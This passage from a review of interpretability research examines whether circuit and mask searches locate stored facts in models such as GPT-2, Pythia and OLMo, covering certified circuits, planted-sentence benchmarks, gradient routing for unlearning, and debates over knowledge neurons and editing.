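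The voting comes with a guarantee against small changes to the dataset. An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. If researchers edit *r* examples and delete each with probability p, all of the edited ones disappear with probability pʳ. The edits can therefore lower a component's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. If the rate was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

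r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Deleting 99% of the examples would extend the guarantee to 59 changes, but each search would then have very little data. The selection rates are estimated from a finite number of runs, so the published guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

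On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched the ordinary circuit's 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30%. On a task about choosing a later year, it needed 1% instead of 4%. Ordinary searches evidently include many edges that are unnecessary for these tasks.

A circuit can be stable under these edits without being unique. A search that always broke ties in favour of the lower-numbered edge would return the same circuit each time, even if others worked equally well. The guarantee also applies to only one search method on one model. Researchers could hold a similar vote over search seeds for mask searches, where the noise comes from the search itself, but the guarantee would not apply because it concerns changes to the data.

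### What each explanation predicts

Low overlap could result from redundancy, superposition or search noise. Redundancy means the model has several routes to the answer, each sufficient alone. If superposition spreads a computation over many weights or neurons, many subsets may capture it about equally well. Search noise means one subnetwork is best but the searches miss it.

| Explanation | More data | Better optimization | Finer units |
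|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Overlap levels off, and the results fall into a few recurring groups | Overlap stays low if the routes are equally good | The same groups recur in more detail |
| Superposition | Overlap levels off, without clear groups | Overlap stays low if many subsets work equally well | Overlap falls for single weights but rises for features that match the computation |
| Search noise | Overlap rises towards 100% if too little data caused the noise | Overlap rises towards 100% if poor optimization caused it | Overlap falls because there are more near-ties, but better searches restore it |

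The penalized searches are evidence that noise is not the only explanation. The penalty lowered average accuracy on the name task only from 99.95% to 99.59%, so other circuits do the task almost as well. But accuracy compares just two names, and a stricter objective might distinguish between them. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the loss considered only the task, and by 34% when it compared the model's probabilities for all words.

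Evidence on finer units is mixed. In GPT-2, masks over single weights overlap less than masks over neurons, which is consistent with both superposition and noise. The features that Li and Subramani tested recurred more than neurons did, as superposition predicts, but mainly on addition.

Bayazit and colleagues could test the alternatives for facts by adding the overlap penalty to their own search, since both methods calculate masks the same way. If a second mask suppressed the same facts as specifically as the first while sharing almost no weights with it, noise alone would be an unlikely explanation. To conclude that the model has two copies of the facts, researchers would also have to show that each set of weights can produce the facts without the other.

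## Whether search methods find where a fact is stored

Redundancy, superposition and search noise are hard to tell apart in GPT-2 because nobody knows in advance which weights hold a given fact. Checking one search method against another doesn't solve this, because a mask search and an attribution method could select the same neurons and both be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such a check circular in *LACUNA*. The alternative is to write new information into weights chosen beforehand and see whether a search finds those weights.

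### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. The sentences were new to the models, whose training data predate 2021. For each sentence, the researchers picked a random 0.1% (about 37 neurons in GPT-2 small) or 1% of a model's feed-forward neurons and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights. They stopped when the model typically gave each next token a probability of about 95%.

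They then tried five ways of finding the planted neurons. Hard Concrete is close to the search by Bayazit and colleagues, since it learns a mask with random noise that favours values near zero or one. Unlike that search, it looks for a few neurons with which the model can still recite the sentence, and it uses no control facts. Slimming learns a mask without noise and allows fractional values. The other three methods score neurons one at a time. One measures how much the loss rises when the neuron is set to zero, one uses the attribution score that Dai and colleagues use for knowledge neurons, and one measures how active the neuron is.

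The table shows the share of planted neurons that each method found when it could select 0.1% of all neurons, the same number that had been planted.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | Not tested |
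| Attribution | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activity | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every method did far better than chance, so searches can at least partly locate a stored sentence. The two learned masks were clearly best in the three larger models. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask evaluates many neurons together. When the methods could select five times as many neurons, Hard Concrete found 68% to 94% of the planted ones.

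A missed neuron is not always an error, because the model may not need every neuron it was allowed to use. In line with this, Hard Concrete found only 30% to 50% of the planted neurons when ten times as many were planted and it could again select as many neurons as were planted.

These scores help interpret the low overlap between repeated searches. Suppose a sentence depends on 100 neurons, and two searches each select 100 neurons, 50 of them correct. If their errors are independent, the searches share about 25 of the 175 neurons selected by either one, a Jaccard overlap of 14%. The weight masks in GPT-2 had an estimated pairwise overlap of about 11%, which is compatible with a single true location. In practice, two searches would probably miss some of the same neurons, which would raise their overlap.

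Chang and colleagues repeated the planting in GPT-2 small with new random choices of neurons, and the scores barely changed. The same sentence could therefore go into two sets of about 37 neurons that would usually share none. When researchers restrict training to randomly chosen neurons, a sentence's content does not determine where the model stores it. Chang and colleagues did not repeat a search on the same planted sentence, which would show how much overlap to expect between searches when a location exists.

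Planted information is probably easier to find than an ordinary fact, because it is all in a few neurons and the model has to recite one exact sentence. Chang and colleagues distinguish reciting a sentence from knowing a fact, which a model should be able to express in different words.

### Sequences memorized in pretraining

The second benchmark uses sequences that the models memorized in ordinary training, including quotations, poems, lists and licence texts. It has 505 sequences for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Nobody knows where these are stored, so the test sets the neurons a search method selects to zero and measures how many tokens of the target sequence the model still predicts correctly. The other memorized sequences serve as controls.

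Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected from Pythia 6.9B lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target sequence and by 14.7 points on the other sequences. Removing the neurons that attribution selected lowered it by 32.3 and 4.9 points, a smaller but proportionally more specific effect. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that either method selected lowered accuracy about twelve times as much on the target sequence as on the others.

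Removing the neurons identified for one postal address also harmed recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. None of the methods could separate the order of the planets from the order of the zodiac signs. Either the methods are too imprecise, or the model uses some of the same neurons for related texts. If the model does share neurons, even a perfect search would find the same overlap, because no set of neurons would belong to one text alone.

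Memorized text was also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing about 300 neurons across 47 layers harmed the target sequence more than removing 300 neurons from almost any single layer. The exception was the lowest layer, but removing neurons there also badly damaged the other sequences.

Chang and colleagues report that both benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, but the Pythia models are a partial exception. In those models, activity found more of the neurons planted at 0.1% than attribution did, while attribution was better at erasing memorized text. A good score on planted sentences is therefore only a rough guide to how well a method works on text the model learned in the usual way.

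### Training that assigns text to chosen weights

Chang and colleagues planted one sentence in a finished model. Other researchers control where information goes while the model is still learning from large amounts of text. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the training data determine which weights can change. With a zero-or-one mask, the update to weight *i* is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η mᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss, η is the step size, and mᵢ is one if the current text may change this weight and zero if not. The whole network still predicts the text, but training on it changes only the chosen region.

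Boglioni and colleagues used this technique on OLMo models with about one billion and seven billion weights. They divided invented profiles of 1,200 people, with details such as email addresses and driving licence numbers, into six groups. Each group had its own random 5% of the maskable weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all weights. The researchers then kept the profiles the model had learned.

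This did little harm to general ability. The models scored about the same as before on four standard tests, except that the larger model's score differed by 4% on one set of science questions. On a harder set, the difference went the other way. A classifier could barely distinguish the planted weights from the others by their distribution.

The researchers then used three published unlearning methods to try to make the models forget three of the groups, whose details were in 15% of the maskable weights. To measure whether the planted weights changed more than the rest, they used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight has a higher change score than a randomly chosen other weight. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, suppressed the addresses well but reached only 0.515.

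This looks much worse than the results of Chang and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. SimNPO changes whatever weights help to lower the probability of the unwanted answers, without searching for where the information is stored, and many different changes can lower that probability. The planted regions are also far larger and consist of single weights instead of neurons. Boglioni and colleagues did not test a mask search, so it is unclear whether one would find the planted weights.

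They also tested a method that was given the right weights and changed only those. Its AUC of 0.915 is largely a result of this restriction, so its other results are more informative. It suppressed the email addresses about as well as SimNPO, preserved the other profiles and had little effect on general ability. After further training on other people's details, it also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. But SimNPO was equally resistant for phone and licence numbers, so changing the right weights did not always make forgetting more durable.

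This method does little damage to the model's general language ability because it adjusts the planted weights instead of setting them all to zero. Those weights already had values from pretraining, and ordinary text continued to change them along with the rest, so zeroing them would erase what they contribute to language in general as well as the profiles. The personal details are in the changes that training made to these weights.

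*Memorization Sinks* (2025) instead reserves a pool of neurons for text that appears repeatedly in training. Each repeated text always activates the same subset of the pool, so those neurons can learn its wording while the other neurons learn what many texts have in common. In small models trained on simple stories, switching off the pool after training left the loss on the repeated texts high, compared with nearly zero for an ordinary model. The method worked at several model sizes but became less effective if a text activated a different subset half the time, or if each text used too large a share of the pool.

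These methods show that a network can keep information in assigned weights and still work. They are not evidence that ordinary training localizes information, because it has no masks to confine what the model learns from a text to particular weights. Boglioni and colleagues caution that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training.

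### Where a fact can be edited

Many studies support a claim about where a fact is stored by changing the model there and checking that its answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is good evidence. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, recalls correctly.

Causal tracing tries to locate a fact by first adding noise to the subject of a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measures how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability appear to carry the most information about the answer.

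They changed facts with ROME, which edits one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

The tracing effect did not predict edit success. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

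Tracing had little variation left to explain in these results. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failed edits in that layer. But Hase and colleagues also found that tracing added little when results were less uniform. They tried five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

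Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. If so, an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Tracing measures where the model carries information while it processes a prompt, which need not be the best place to change the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing had also highlighted the last word of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it edits the model's response to that word.

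Chang and colleagues conclude from this dispute that removing neurons is a stricter test than editing weights. An edit can adjust weights in so many ways that it may succeed in the wrong place, whereas setting a few neurons to zero leaves much less freedom. However, the removed neurons may be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it.

### Storage or routing

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the idea that feed-forward weights store facts "at best, an oversimplification". They applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to grammar in BERT, using 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". One neuron had high attribution scores for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of the words.

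The method thus finds a few neurons for a rule of grammar as readily as for a fact about a capital city, so finding a small group of neurons doesn't show that they store a fact about the world. They still might, since a model could store both grammar and facts in its feed-forward layers.

Niu and colleagues also argue that edits do not behave like changes in knowledge. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit stops the model from associating dentists with "toothache", it should also stop the model from associating them with "tooth pain". The editing method ROME did badly on both kinds of test. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

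Part of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. If knowing a fact only means completing a sentence correctly, a model could store the two directions of a relation in different weights. An edit that changed only one direction would then be incomplete, but it would not show that nothing was stored. Similarly, when Elhelo and colleagues removed components a model needed for one question format, the model still answered in others. Niu and colleagues apply a stricter standard, by which a model that cannot connect these forms does not know the fact.

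*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint about the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, challenges search methods more directly. Balogh scored this layer's neurons by attribution on 20 factual prompts and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons each made the list for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". If neurons stored individual facts, the lists should have differed more.

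Setting the 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. Removing attention heads lowered the right answer's probability by 1.4 points. Balogh concludes that the neurons are routing infrastructure, which amplifies or suppresses information that has already arrived from elsewhere.

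The rise is puzzling because a positive attribution score means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the right answer's probability. Zeroing 20 such neurons together could raise it only if their effects interact strongly. Or the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores, in which case many of the 20 would not be knowledge neurons as Dai and colleagues define them. Balogh does not say which explanation applies.

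Balogh also took the top neurons for each prompt separately, without Dai and colleagues' filter, which keeps only neurons that recur across prompts for the same fact. But that filter alone wouldn't exclude the neurons Balogh found, because it would keep any neuron that scores highly on every prompt, whatever the fact.

In BERT, such neurons seem to be rare. Facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, and zeroing a fact's neurons made the right answer less likely. The models' tasks may explain part of the contrast. BERT fills a gap using the words on both sides, so little besides a name fits in "The capital of France is ___." GPT-2 uses only the words before the gap, and "The capital of France is" could continue with "the" or "a". Neurons that favour common words would then compete with the factual answer much more in GPT-2 than in BERT. Balogh leaves open whether the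 neurons in BERT store facts.

Other GPT-2 results are also evidence against treating every high-scoring neuron as routing. When Chang and colleagues planted information in 0.1% of GPT-2 small's neurons, attribution found more than half of those neurons. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that attribution selected made the model forget memorized sequences. Both tests covered many layers, while Balogh examined only the last, where GPT-2's answer is often already determined. Balogh accepts that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers may promote the right answer, as earlier work found.

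### Written, needed or changeable

Tests that all seem to locate a fact can give different results. For example, suppose a model's score for "Dublin" is a × b + c, where a, b and c are weights. At first, a is 0, b is 3 and c is 0. Researchers then train only a, which rises to 2, so the score becomes 6.

| Question | Test | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Where did training write the fact? | Planting it in known weights | a |
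| What does its expression depend on? | Removing weights | a and b |
| Where can researchers change it? | Editing weights | a, b or c |

Removing either a or b brings the score to zero, although b had the same value before the model learned the fact. Setting c to −6 also brings the score to zero, although c had no part in the original answer. A search that returns b correctly identifies a parameter the answer depends on, but not one that training changed to store the fact. A successful edit to c doesn't show that c is either kind of parameter.

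The masks in GPT-2 are evidence about the second question, because Bayazit and colleagues selected them by the effect of removing weights. For facts learned in ordinary pretraining, researchers could approach the first question by comparing copies of a model saved before and after it learned a fact. But the model would also have been trained on many other texts in between, and these would have changed the same weights.
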